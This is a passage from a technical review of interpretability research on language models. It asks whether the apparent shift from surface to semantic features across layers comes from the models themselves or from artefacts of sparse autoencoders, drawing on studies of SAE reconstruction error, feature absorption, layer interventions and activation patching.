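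Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, too few to tell a slow decline in error from a faster one towards a higher floor. Zaher and colleagues therefore left out the floor when they compared all the layers, and estimated it at only three layers of each model. In Gemma-2-2B, the exponent at these three layers was between 0.38 and 0.40 with a floor. Without a floor, it fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as the activations became more curved. Quadrupling the width would cut the error by 27% with an exponent of 0.23, but by only 15% with an exponent of 0.12. Extra features therefore help much less at some layers than at others, mainly because the floor there is higher. Part of the floor may come from incomplete training, since the widest Gemma Scope SAEs received only about a quarter of the text that the OpenAI results suggest they need.

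To explain the differences between layers, Zaher and colleagues measured the geometry of the activations. They estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN. They measured curvature as the increase in variance left unexplained by a fixed number of directions when a neighbourhood grows from 30 activations to 200. On a flat surface, the same directions would fit both neighbourhoods equally well. Intrinsic dimension peaked near the middle of the network, while curvature rose through the early layers and then stayed high.

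A linear regression then predicted each layer's exponent, fitted without a floor and at $k = 50$. A stricter test left out a block of neighbouring layers, plus one more layer on each side, and predicted the exponents in the block from the remaining layers. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation that a predictor explains. A negative value means predicting the average for every layer would have been more accurate.

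| Predictor | Gemma-2-2B, all layers | Gemma-2-2B, held-out blocks | Gemma-2-9B, all layers | Gemma-2-9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic polynomial | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

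Depth alone fits the exponents almost perfectly but fails on the held-out blocks, where dimension and curvature together still explain most of the variation. This favours geometry, but the test puts depth at a disadvantage because a curve in depth has to extrapolate into the missing block, while the geometric predictors use measurements from inside it. When Zaher and colleagues first removed the smooth effect of depth, only about 1% of the variation remained, and geometry could not predict it. The regression therefore shows that geometry and reconstruction are closely associated, but not that one causes the other.

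An experiment by Zaher and colleagues with artificial data comes closer to showing a cause. They built 150 manifolds, shapes that look flat up close, in a 128-dimensional space. Each had between 4 and 16 intrinsic dimensions, and they varied its curvature independently. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active features on these manifolds, at five widths from 256 to 4,096.

Curvature should matter only if the active features are too few to describe how a manifold bends. A manifold with $d$ dimensions needs $d$ directions for its local slope and up to $d(d+1)/2$ more for its bending. That makes 27 for six dimensions, within the limit of 32, but 35 for seven. The main analysis therefore used the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions:

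| Outcome | Explained by dimension alone | Explained by curvature alone | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the error falls with width | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error at the largest width | 23% | 51% | 76% |

The SAEs reconstructed the 13 flat manifolds almost perfectly. Curvature therefore mainly determines the error that remains in a wide dictionary, while intrinsic dimension mainly limits how much extra features help. Zaher and colleagues also estimated the remaining error in Gemma and found that it was higher at layers with higher dimension and curvature, though they compared only six layers.

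These results weaken one argument for a stage. If a model's dictionaries change most at the layers where its intrinsic dimension peaks, both measurements could reflect the same change in meaning, or the peak could make the activations harder to reconstruct and so change which features the SAE learns. Their agreement is therefore not fully independent confirmation of a stage. It would still count against the strong artefact reading, because the geometry exists in the model's activations without any SAE. Probes are a more independent check on the dictionaries, since they use the whole activation, including the part that an SAE misses.

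### What the dictionary leaves out

Uneven reconstruction can distort the measured shift in either direction, depending on what is missing. If the error contains mostly semantic information, the count of semantic features is too low in the middle layers, where the error is largest, and the true rise towards the middle is stronger than it looks. If the error contains mostly surface detail, the middle layers look more semantic than they are. Zaher and colleagues did not sort features or errors by meaning, so their results are compatible with both possibilities.

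Earlier work on the middle layers of the same Gemma models found that one part of the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary became ten times wider. Researchers have also found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction can increase a model's prediction loss several times as much as a random change of the same size, so what the reconstruction leaves out seems to matter for prediction. But a language model also needs surface information to predict tokens, so a large effect on predictions does not show that the missing part is semantic.

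The two main explanations of the floor also differ on whether the missing part of an activation carries meaning. The OpenAI researchers suggested that some of an activation may be unstructured noise, in which case the dictionary loses no meaning by leaving it out. Curvature can cause error even where the activations are highly structured. For a cyclic concept such as the days of the week, the activations might lie on a circle. An SAE with a few directions around the circle could identify the approximate day but miss the exact position, and the lost detail would be semantic.

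Dorrell shows that even an optimal dictionary can leave a feature in the reconstruction error if that feature varies widely while each of the dictionary's features is off. It can't leave out a feature that appears only together with one in the dictionary, because adding part of the missing feature's direction to the existing one would lower the total loss. If the dictionary has a feature for dogs, that feature must include part of the direction for labradors. Features are easier to leave out when they are weak or the sparsity penalty is high. A weak topic signal that occurs with many different words could therefore remain in the error, but so could a formatting pattern that occurs with many different topics.

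### Training on one token at a time

The training objective of an ordinary SAE ignores the fact that neighbouring tokens belong to the same passage. To change this, Bhalla and colleagues reserved 20% of a dictionary's features for content that persists through a text and let the other 80% vary from token to token. The reserved features are trained to reconstruct as much of the activation as they can on their own, and the others reconstruct the rest.

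A further term applies only to the reserved features. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be their activations at token $t$ of passage $i$, in a batch of $N$ passages. Training then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(\cos(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\right)},$$

together with a matching term that reverses the comparison. The value is low when two neighbouring tokens from one passage have similar activations and tokens from different passages do not. Without the comparison between passages, the reserved features could satisfy the requirement by staying the same for every text.

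Bhalla and colleagues tested these temporal SAEs at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probes using a few temporal SAE features identified the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, more accurately than probes using ordinary SAE features. They were almost as accurate as the ordinary probes on parts of speech. In Gemma, the temporal dictionary explained 75% of the variance and an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary explained 76%. Dictionaries trained on the same layer can therefore have quite different balances of surface and semantic information at nearly the same reconstruction quality, so a dictionary's balance depends partly on how it was trained.

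Accuracy also depended on the form of the new term. In Pythia, a simpler penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens reduced accuracy on subjects by 7 percentage points and on question identity by 10. Comparing each token with a random earlier one, rather than the previous one, raised accuracy on question identity by 11 points and lowered it on parts of speech by 10, but changed it on subjects by only 2. A weakness of these tests is that information can persist across a text without being about its meaning, as language and formatting do. A probe can also often identify an exam subject from its vocabulary.

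Wang and colleagues changed both the objective and the size of the input. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average activation of a span of text. Cross-Chunk predicts the average activation of a neighbouring span, which the language model has processed separately. Neighbouring spans often share a subject but not exact wording, so surface detail should help less with prediction than with reconstruction. Joint-Chunk combines the two tasks.

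In their blinded census, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged 1,000 random features from each dictionary. All the dictionaries came from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B. The judge classed a feature as semantic only if at least six of its ten passages shared a concept and no surface rule was enough to explain them. The other possible verdicts were that a surface rule explained the passages or that they followed no reusable rule.

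| SAE | What it encodes | What it has to predict | Semantic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | One token | The same token's activation | 17.2% |
| Temporal | One token | The same activation, with similar features on neighbouring tokens | 16.8% |
| Mean-Chunk | Average of a span | The same average | 34.8% |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | Average of a span | Its own average and a neighbouring span's | 29.5% to 34.4% |

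The other 82.8% of BatchTopK features include those for which the judge found no reusable rule, so they are not all surface features. The census's published shares therefore show how common semantic features are, but not the ratio of semantic to surface features.

Encoding spans of text roughly doubled the share of semantic features, but the temporal SAE did no better than the ordinary one. This seems to conflict with Bhalla and colleagues' results, though the two studies used different language models and measured different things. A few very useful features can raise a probe's accuracy without raising the share of semantic features in a random sample.

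Averaging removes much of the detail of individual tokens before training starts. The Mean-Chunk result therefore shows that the unit of text affects how many features look semantic, but not that an ordinary dictionary represents individual tokens incorrectly. To explain why a model produced a particular word, researchers may need the detail that averaging removes.

One of Wang and colleagues' tests separated meaning from wording more directly. They used passages in which someone revises a plan, rewritten without cue words such as "wait". The selected Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of them, while the features from the token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. But the test was biased against the token-level features, because the rewriting removed the words on which they had fired and did nothing equivalent to the chunk-level features. On the original passages, across five kinds of reasoning,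 the temporal SAE had the best detection rate.

Neither study shows whether a different objective changes the depth profile, because Wang and colleagues used a single layer and Bhalla and colleagues report their main results for one layer of each model. Training ordinary and chunk-level SAEs on every layer of one model would test this. If the chunk-level objective raised the semantic share mostly in early layers, the shift would shrink, which would mean that ordinary training had exaggerated it. If the increase were similar at all depths, the shift would remain. Cho and colleagues' comparison of SAE families suggests that such profiles can change with the method, but it counted only single-token features and also varied the width.

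### Absorption, step by step

The pressure towards few active features can also keep a general feature from activating on some inputs it should cover. Suppose a model adds a unit vector $a$ to the activation for every word that starts with S, and a perpendicular unit vector $b$ to the activation for "short". The activation for "short" then contains $a + b$.

A dictionary with one feature for $a$ and one for $b$ has to use both on "short". Under the penalty that Templeton and colleagues used, this costs

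$$\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda.$$

Now replace the second feature with one that points along $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. At an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, it reconstructs $a+b$ exactly, and the cost falls to

$$\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda.$$

The S feature no longer needs to fire on "short", though it still fires on "snake" or "silver" unless those words have features of their own. This is called feature absorption. The second dictionary reconstructs just as well with fewer active features, so training should prefer it. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but absorption still helps because using one active feature instead of two leaves room for another.

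The S feature would probably keep the label "words starting with S" even if it missed some of the most common ones. Both features respond to form, so absorption does not change the number of surface features in this example. It can change that number when the general feature is semantic. If many breeds have their own features, a dog feature may stop firing on "labrador", "poodle" and "terrier". The dictionary then represents most of the concept through features that each fire on one word, and a test such as token entropy would count these as surface features. The remaining dog feature would also fail a test that replaces "dog" with "labrador".

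Absorption should therefore lower semantic counts, and it could do so more in early layers. It requires a word-specific feature that can absorb a general one, and such features are more likely where activations depend mainly on the current token. Lowering early counts more would make the shift look larger than it is. This argument is plausible but indirect, because it rests on theory rather than layer-by-layer measurements of absorption.

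Evidence is mixed on whether trained SAEs behave as the theory predicts. Dorrell proved that a dictionary at the minimum of the objective has no feature that is active only when another is active. Dorrell also checked a related condition in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features. The number of violating pairs grew when the same SAE received activations from layers farther away, which is another reason for caution about experiments that apply one layer's dictionary to another layer.

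*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a very different result with artificial data containing 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Some features formed nested pairs, in which one was active only when the other was. None of the 200 trained SAEs recovered all the features, but none merged two into one. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly by using 12 to 28 times as many active features as the data contained. Changing the proportion of nested pairs had almost no effect. The result shows that training can stop far from the dictionary that theory describes, but it may not carry over to Gemma Scope or Llama Scope, because these were plain ReLU SAEs without the techniques that many modern ones use to revive inactive features.

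### Width and the sparsity limit

Widening a dictionary tends to split its features. A single feature for mathematics in a narrow dictionary may become separate features for geometry and topology in a wider one. Dorrell shows that this splitting does not naturally stop at the level of human concepts. If two features with different directions are active on one data point, a single feature aligned with that point can reconstruct it with lower loss. With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary can therefore use one feature per data point, although points that lie in the same direction from the dictionary's offset can share one.

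Splitting can raise or lower the share of surface features. Dividing a mathematics feature into geometry and topology adds semantic features, while dividing a feature for "the" according to the surrounding text adds features that each fire on a single token. The effect may also depend on depth. Before the first attention block, a token's vector depends only on its identity and position, so a wider dictionary has little variation to divide. Once attention adds context, vectors for the same token spread in many directions and may require many features. These would still count as surface features by token entropy, but a judge who noticed that one fires on "the" only in legal texts might call it semantic.

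A stricter sparsity limit can have the opposite effect and favour broad features over narrow ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a family of related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear. Each active member adds a shared direction for fruit, plus a direction of its own with length $\rho$. If $m$ members are active and each active feature costs $\lambda$, using a feature for every member costs $\lambda m$ and leaves no error. Using only the fruit feature costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\rho^2 m$. The broad feature is cheaper when

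$$\lambda > \rho^2\,\frac{m}{m-1}.$$

With $\rho^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is 1 for two active members and 0.625 for five. Zhang and colleagues also call this collapse "absorption", but here the narrow features disappear, whereas in the example of "short" the narrow feature partly replaced the broad one. A strict limit could therefore reduce the number of word-specific features and raise the semantic share, but also lose the differences between members of a family.

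Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of this trade-off in SAEs for Pythia-160M. They measured how much more closely the decoder directions matched a word family's shared direction than the directions of its individual members. On held-out families, the differences followed the predicted order, with rank correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. In the initial families, the pattern was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3.

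This looks like a sparsity effect that varies with depth, but the layers are hard to compare. The family direction was an average at layer 6 and a principal component at layer 11, and Zhang and colleagues chose both after looking at the initial families. The absence at layer 3 may also mean that the model has not formed these families by that layer, in which case the dictionaries would reflect a change in the model.

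### Which faults could create the shift

Suppose a share $s_\ell$ of the features that layer $\ell$ really contains are semantic. Let $c$ be the average number of dictionary entries for a semantic feature, divided by the average number for a surface feature. The semantic share in the dictionary, $\hat s_\ell$, is then

$$\hat s_\ell = \frac{c\,s_\ell}{c\,s_\ell + 1 - s_\ell},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
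\frac{\hat s_\ell}{1-\hat s_\ell} = c\,\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}.$$

The method multiplies the odds that a feature is semantic by $c$. If $c$ is the same at every layer, a flat profile stays flat and a rising one keeps rising. But even a constant bias can change the shape of a rise, as an invented five-layer model shows:

| Layer | True semantic share | In the dictionary, $c = 1/4$ | In the dictionary, $c = 4$ |
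|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 50% |
| 2 | 35% | 12% | 68% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 65% | 32% | 88% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% | 94% |

The true share of semantic features rises in equal steps and reaches 50% at layer 3. With a bias against semantic features, the measured share doesn't reach 50% until layer 5, and its largest steps come near the end. A bias in their favour moves the 50% point to layer 1 and puts the largest steps near the start. A constant bias can therefore support the weak artefact reading but not the strong one.

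$c$ would have to grow about sixteenfold between the first layer and the last to produce a false rise from 6% to 50% in a model with no change. Switching from BatchTopK to Mean-Chunk at layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B multiplied the odds of a semantic feature by about 2.6. That figure comes from one layer and one judge, so it is not an upper limit. But an ordinary family of SAEs uses the same objective at every layer, and its bias would have to vary between layers by much more than it differed between these two objectives.

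The token-by-token objective is the same at every layer, but its effect may differ between layers. Where token identity accounts for most of the variance in activations, learning token features reduces an SAE's loss more. This could exaggerate the surface-to-semantic shift, but only because the activations themselves change with depth. Heap and colleagues' results support this reading, since the same kind of training on random networks produced no rise in token entropy. These results do not rule out distortions that depend on the geometry of a trained model's activations.

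The sparsity limit seems mostly to change the overall level of the measured curves, not their shape. Zaher and colleagues found that allowing more active features lowered reconstruction error at all depths without changing the shape of its profile. Karne's overlap curves for Gemma 3 also kept their shape when the width or sparsity changed. Both results come from Gemma models and Gemma Scope dictionaries, so they may not hold for other training recipes.

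Reconstruction error peaks near the middle layers and then dips, so it does not match the steady rise in abstraction across the descriptions that Boggust and colleagues collected. Uneven reconstruction could more easily produce a false peak in semantic features in the middle layers, like the peak in GPT-2 XL, but only if the information missing from those layers were mostly about surface properties. Measuring how well probes can read surface and semantic properties from the error at each layer would test this.

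Absorption and splitting are harder to dismiss, because both depend on how concepts and words occur together in the activations, which changes with depth. Absorption would exaggerate the shift if it affected early layers most. Splitting could exaggerate or hide the shift, depending on how a study classifies a feature that fires on one token in one kind of text. Absorption can be measured with first-letter features, because a word's spelling shows whether the feature should have fired. Repeating that test at every layer, for both first letters and a semantic category such as dog breeds, would show whether absorption declines with depth.

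## Layer interventions and the location of the boundary

Biases in a dictionary cannot affect an experiment that changes the language model's own computation and records the output. Such experiments also address two requirements for a computational stage that labels, probes and dimension estimates leave open: the blocks in a range of layers must produce the new content, and later processing must depend on it. Deleting or moving a layer shows which predictions fail when that layer is missing or out of place. Copying a vector from one run into another shows what information that vector alone can supply.

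Interventions and dictionaries both show a boundary at the first block of GPT-2 Small, but this is too early to be the shift from surface to meaning. Interventions also show an abrupt transition in the middle of a network, but only at a single token position.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues intervened on every layer of four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. A deletion skips a whole block, so the residual stream reaches the next block unchanged. A swap runs block $\ell+1$ before block $\ell$. They did no further training before comparing the altered model's next-token predictions with the intact model's.

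The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. This range cannot include interventions on the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model's predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Deleting layers in the middle of the network did little harm, and swapping them did even less.

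The robustness of the middle layers is a difficulty for the view that the shift is a computational stage. Lad and colleagues say semantic features are built in these layers, yet no single layer there seems essential. In Pythia-6.9B, intrinsic dimension peaks at layer 13 of 32, well inside the robust region. If one layer in this region supplied most of the semantic content and later layers relied on it, deleting that layer should do obvious damage.

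But the average prediction can miss a loss of meaning, because many next tokens follow from grammar or a fixed phrase and a model can predict them with little semantic content. Baroni and colleagues used a more specific test and found that deleting layers inside the dimension peak often changed predictions for deeply nested sentences. A layer may also contribute even if deleting it has a small effect, because several layers may do overlapping work and later layers can partly make up for a missing one.

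The damage at the first layer has the opposite problem, since later layers might fail simply because they receive unfamiliar vectors. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer extends the embedding, converting token vectors into the form the rest of the network uses. This fits the break Cho and colleagues found between the dictionaries on either side of GPT-2 Small's first block.

### What a swap can reveal about a boundary

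Let $f$ and $g$ be the functions that two neighbouring blocks add to the stream. The intact model computes

$$h + f(h) + g\big(h + f(h)\big),$$

while the swapped model computes $h + g(h) + f\big(h + g(h)\big)$. If the additions are small relative to $h$, the difference between the two results is approximately

$$J_g f - J_f g,$$

where $J_g$ and $J_f$ are the matrices of derivatives that describe how each block's output responds to a change in its input. Deleting the first of the two blocks instead changes the result by about $f + J_g f$. A swap is therefore harmless when neither block responds much to what the other writes, even if both are important. This may be why swaps did less harm than deletions.

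If there is a sharp boundary between stages, swapping the two layers on either side of it should do more harm than swapping two layers within a stage. Layers within a stage could work in parallel, but the first layer after the boundary would depend on the finished result of the stage before it. Lad and colleagues found the middle layers robust to swaps throughout, which is evidence against a boundary where one layer's output is indispensable to the next.

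The small effect of swapping adjacent layers is much weaker evidence against a stage that spans many layers than against one confined to a single layer. Suppose layers 1 to 10 contribute equally to a set of semantic features that layer 11 uses. If layers 10 and 11 are swapped, layer 11 still receives nine tenths of the features. Moving layer 11 before layer 1 would remove all of them from its input, but Lad and colleagues swapped only adjacent layers. Averaging over tokens could also hide a sharp transition that occurs at different depths for different tokens.

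### Evidence for the four stages

Lad and colleagues combined the interventions with several other measurements to support their four stages. Using a similarity measure that compares how two layers arrange the same inputs, they found blocks of similar layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, which suggests groups of layers with related functions. Lad and colleagues did not estimate where each block begins and ends.

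**Detokenization.** Attention falls mostly on nearby tokens in early layers and becomes less local with depth. Lad and colleagues also looked for attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, that join the pieces of a split word. They used 16-token sequences in which the last four tokens formed one word, such as "refurbishments". In head 5 of layer 2 in Pythia-2.8B, the final piece attended most strongly to the first piece. Sequences without such a word did not show this pattern.

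The pattern fits the idea that early layers assemble words, but attention weights show only where a head reads from, not what it writes or whether later layers depend on it. Deleting the first layer cannot settle this, because it removes everything the layer does, including the conversion of the embedding. A causal test would disable the head on one word that is split into several tokens and check whether later layers still represent the word's meaning. Copying the last token's vector from an intact run into the run with the head disabled, one layer at a time, would then show how early the model has finished assembling the word.

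Even a clear result would not show that the model had shifted to representing meaning. A feature that fires whenever the four tokens of "refurbishments" appear in order is still a surface feature, because a spelling rule explains when it fires. Detokenization may be necessary for representing what the word means, but the two could happen at different depths.

The main evidence comes from a probe that takes a word's vectors from two sentences and predicts whether the word has the same meaning in both. "Bank", for example, can mean the side of a river or a place that gets robbed. This is a good test of meaning because the spelling stays the same. In five models from different families, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. But it stayed below about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the probe recovered only a little of the distinction at any layer.

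Lad and colleagues also applied the logit lens and found that the predicted next-token distribution stays uncertain through the early and middle layers. They suggest that the model has semantic features by then but has not yet used them for prediction. Another possible explanation is that the logit lens decodes these layers poorly. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* trained a separate linear correction for each layer, applied before the unembedding. From the first layer on, the corrected lens ranked the model's eventual prediction first at roughly a fifth to a third of positions, while the plain logit lens did so at about 1%. Some of these early matches probably don't require semantic features, since the next token can often be guessed from the current one alone.

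**Prediction ensembling.** "Prediction neurons", whose output strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, begin to appear in feed-forward blocks around the model's midpoint. Their share of neurons peaks at about 85% of the model's depth. In GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues trained probes on these neurons to detect whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model itself. The neurons therefore carry complementary information, but the experiment did not test whether the model combines it as the probes do.

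In the residual sharpening stage, near the output, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them. This stage has the most direct causal support, from an experiment in which Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating layers from the second half of the network made the final prediction more certain than in the original model. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of depth also improved benchmark results.

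The causal evidence is therefore strongest at the two ends of the network. In the middle, where semantic features should form, the main finding is that no single layer is essential.

### Where a multilingual model fixes its language and content

Activation patching, which copies vectors from one run into another, has produced a more precise map. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, selected sentences that a model translates well in one direction but poorly in another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position of the successful prompt into the failing run at one layer, then let the model finish the computation and generate a translation. The last position always holds the colon after the name of the target language.

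Patching could improve a translation by supplying the sentence's content or a general signal, such as an instruction to write English. To distinguish these, Qian and Scherrer repeated each patch with a vector from a different sentence and with the average of all successful vectors. They also tried adding the average difference between successful and failing runs. Only the vector from the matching sentence can supply its content. They measured translation quality with chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short character and word sequences a translation shares with a reference.

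In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, three changes occurred in order:

- **A default to English, at layers 15 to 16.** For 980 items where the successful run translated into English, patches before layer 15 improved the score by less than 2 points. The improvement was 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16. A vector from an unrelated sentence did just as well, with 7.8 and 28.5 points, so this change concerns the language of the output.
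- **Content, at layer 17.** For 1,403 items where both runs translated into the same language, the matching sentence's advantage over an unrelated one grew from 0.43 points at layer 16 to 4.43 at layer 17.
- **A specific language other than English, at about layer 24.** Patching switched at most 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, and only 12% between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish.

A reading test gave an even clearer result for content. Patching the vector from a successful run raised accuracy on four-way multiple-choice questions from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With vectors from other questions, accuracy levelled off at 0.26, about what guessing would give. Accuracy was 0.10 without a patch and 0.87 with a patch at the final layer, so the share of the total rise within this one step is

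$$\frac{0.71-0.22}{0.87-0.10}\approx 64\%.$$

An even rise over 33 steps would give 3%. By this measure, the change is extremely sharp.

At layer 17, however, the information available at the last position changes. The model has to process the passage at the passage's own tokens, and attention then has to carry the result to the end of the prompt. A patch at layer 16 probably fails because the last position still reads from the failing prompt afterwards. At layer 17, the copied vector already includes what attention collected from the successful prompt. The model could have worked out the passage's meaning at layer 5 and moved it to the last position only at layer 17. Qian and Scherrer likewise caution that their curves need not show where the computation takes place. Patching the passage's own tokens at successive layers would come closer to locating that computation.

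The order was the same in two other models. Content became available at layer 19 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and at layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, in each case one layer after the default to English. At these layers, the matching sentence had an advantage of 3.63 and 2.06 points, respectively. But in Llama, the change to English was gradual over layers 10 to 13, and the matching sentence already had a small advantage of 0.74 points at layer 13. The same method can therefore show a step in one model and a gradual change in another, and this difference cannot come from a dictionary because the method does not use one.

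### Sparse features at the patched layers

Qian and Scherrer also tested how well SAE features describe these changes in Gemma-3-4B. They measured how much of the average difference between successful and failing runs lay within the span of 50 selected features' writing directions. The share was 80% at layer 13, 48% at layer 15, 54% at layer 16 and 76% at layer 17. All four shares are far above the 2% expected from 50 random directions in the model's 2,560 dimensions, but the features describe the difference worst at the layers where the output switches to English.

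Copying or adding whole vectors made 76% to 97% of outputs English, while intervening on selected features left the share at its baseline of 0% to 5%. Using up to 100 features or quadrupling their strength did not raise it. A better choice of features might have worked, but the result supports the weak artefact reading, that a dictionary can largely fail to capture a transition that clearly affects the model's output.

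The dictionary and the patches gave consistent results for content. Features that were active for at least 90% of sentences accounted for 76% of the activation at layer 16 but only 57% at layer 17, as sentence-specific features became more important. Removing the sentence-specific features from the copied vector improved translations by 4.60 points at layer 16 and worsened them by 3.58 points at layer 17. Removing the same amount of activation from random features produced worse translations at both layers, so the effect depended on which features were removed.

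This is the closest match so far between a change in SAE features and a causal change in the same model. But both measurements use the same vectors at the same position, so both may reflect the same content arriving there. Qian and Scherrer could not repeat the comparison properly in Llama because Llama Scope reconstructed the patched vectors too poorly.

### Why meaning could peak in the middle

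*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that fits this order, in which content comes first and the target language later. It uses artificial languages generated from tree-shaped grammars. Translations share the upper levels of the tree, which represent meaning, but use different rules and symbols at the lower levels. The best possible predictor works up the tree from the observed tokens and then back down to the next token.

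With four levels of rules, the calculation takes seven steps. If two levels are language-specific, the predictor handles language-specific information at step 1, shared information at steps 2 to 5, and language-specific information again at steps 6 and 7. Doshi and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on these languages and found that translations were most similar in the middle layers, as the theory predicts. OLMo-3-7B showed a similar profile for English and Polish. The theory therefore explains why an overlap like the one Karne measured between English and Russian could rise and then fall.

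In the theory, shared information begins at a definite step only because the grammar has a definite split. Abstraction within the shared part is gradual, with each step moving up one level. Natural languages have no such clean split, so the boundary in a real model need not be as sharp.

Information carried forward from earlier layers can also hide the transition. Doshi and colleagues predicted that translations would look more alike after removing the part of each layer that is linearly predictable from the previous one, and confirmed this in pretrained models. The information a layer adds can therefore depend less on the input language than the full residual stream does.

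### Phases found in the data and phases fixed in advance

Several papers from 2026 divide a network into phases by the geometry of its activations. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of neighbouring layers. In GPT-2 Small, it was 0.35 to 0.55 in an "encoding" phase, 0.70 to 0.85 in an "elaboration" phase and 0.60 to 0.70 in "output preparation". They describe the phase boundaries as consistent across three models, but they give no procedure for detecting them and place them at exactly one quarter and three quarters of depth in every model, so the boundaries agree by construction.

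The similarity also depends on the size of an update as well as its content. If a block adds a vector perpendicular to the stream and $r$ times as long, the cosine between the old and new streams is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

A cosine of 0.45 corresponds to $r\approx 2$ and a cosine of 0.78 to $r\approx 0.8$. The change from encoding to elaboration could therefore mean only that updates become smaller relative to a growing stream.

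Similarity stayed above 0.92 at every layer in Pandey and colleagues' untrained control. This shows that the architecture alone does not produce the profile, although freshly initialised weights usually differ in scale from trained ones.

They also report that the vectors of an ambiguous word in two contexts begin to separate about 22% of the way through the model's layers, while those of unambiguous words hardly separate. If a replication confirmed this, it would be a useful estimate of where context starts to settle a word's sense. Until then the numbers deserve little weight, because the figure's caption attributes its 6.5-fold separation to "mock data", whereas the text gives ratios of 4.9 to 5.6.

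*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* estimated its boundaries from data. For each layer, it found the directions in the residual stream that that layer's linear correction changes most, then used principal angles to compare these directions between neighbouring layers. Across eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the similarity rose, levelled off and then fell, with average breakpoints at about 20% and 79% of depth.

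The method assumes exactly two breakpoints, one in each half of the network. It finds each from the distance between the curve and a straight line, so a smooth hump would also produce two. For a perfect parabola, drawing one line in each half would put them at 25% and 75% of the network's depth. The estimates barely changed with the number of directions, which supports the overall shape but not sharp boundaries. The corrected lens's accuracy also rose smoothly through all three phases.

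In larger models, the extra layers mostly lengthened the middle phase, while the first phase grew slowly and the last hardly grew at all. In the Qwen models, ten extra layers moved the first breakpoint by about one layer. A boundary can therefore fall at nearly the same layer in two models but at different fractions of their depth. For example, layer 6 is 21% of the way through a 28-layer model but only 9% of the way through a 64-layer one.

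In Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, the word "phase" distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones, rather than early layers from late ones. For each document, they measured the offset $\delta$ between its average token vector and that of other documents, along with the covariance $C$ of the vectors within the document. These give two quantities:

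$$u = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} C^2}}, \qquad d_C = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr} C^2}.$$

A high $u$ makes it easy to tell which document a token comes from. $d_C$ is the effective number of directions in which a document's tokens vary, so if they vary equally along 50 directions, $d_C$ is 50.

The eight trained models, with 28 to 48 blocks each, all entered the same small region of the plane formed by $u$ and $d_C$ at a median depth of 11% and stayed there. Most of the 156 untrained networks moved away from it. Vectors within a document tended to become nearly identical when the random weights were small, and documents became hard to tell apart when the weights were large. A single random network is therefore a weak control, because its behaviour depends on the scale of its weights.

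The 11% figure comes from data, but Song and colleagues defined the region by where the later layers of trained models lie, so a layer that enters it has started to resemble those layers in two respects. The value of $u$ rises quickly in the early layers and slowly afterwards, so information about the document accumulates early. That information includes style and vocabulary as well as topic, so the rise does not necessarily reflect a gain in meaning.

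In *TGO-III*, Kapil and Upla (2026) examine a proposed "transition zone" in a 12-block vision transformer trained to classify images. Their earlier work placed a change in geometry at blocks 4 and 5. In the new measurements, image classes separate most strongly in the last blocks, and probe accuracy rises faster after about block 10. They therefore now treat the zone as the beginning of geometric specialisation, not as the point where semantic representations are complete.

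The revision shows that a change in geometry and a gain in semantic information can occur far apart in one network. It is weak evidence about where either occurs in a language model, because a classifier has to separate classes most clearly at its output, whereas a language model has to predict tokens there.

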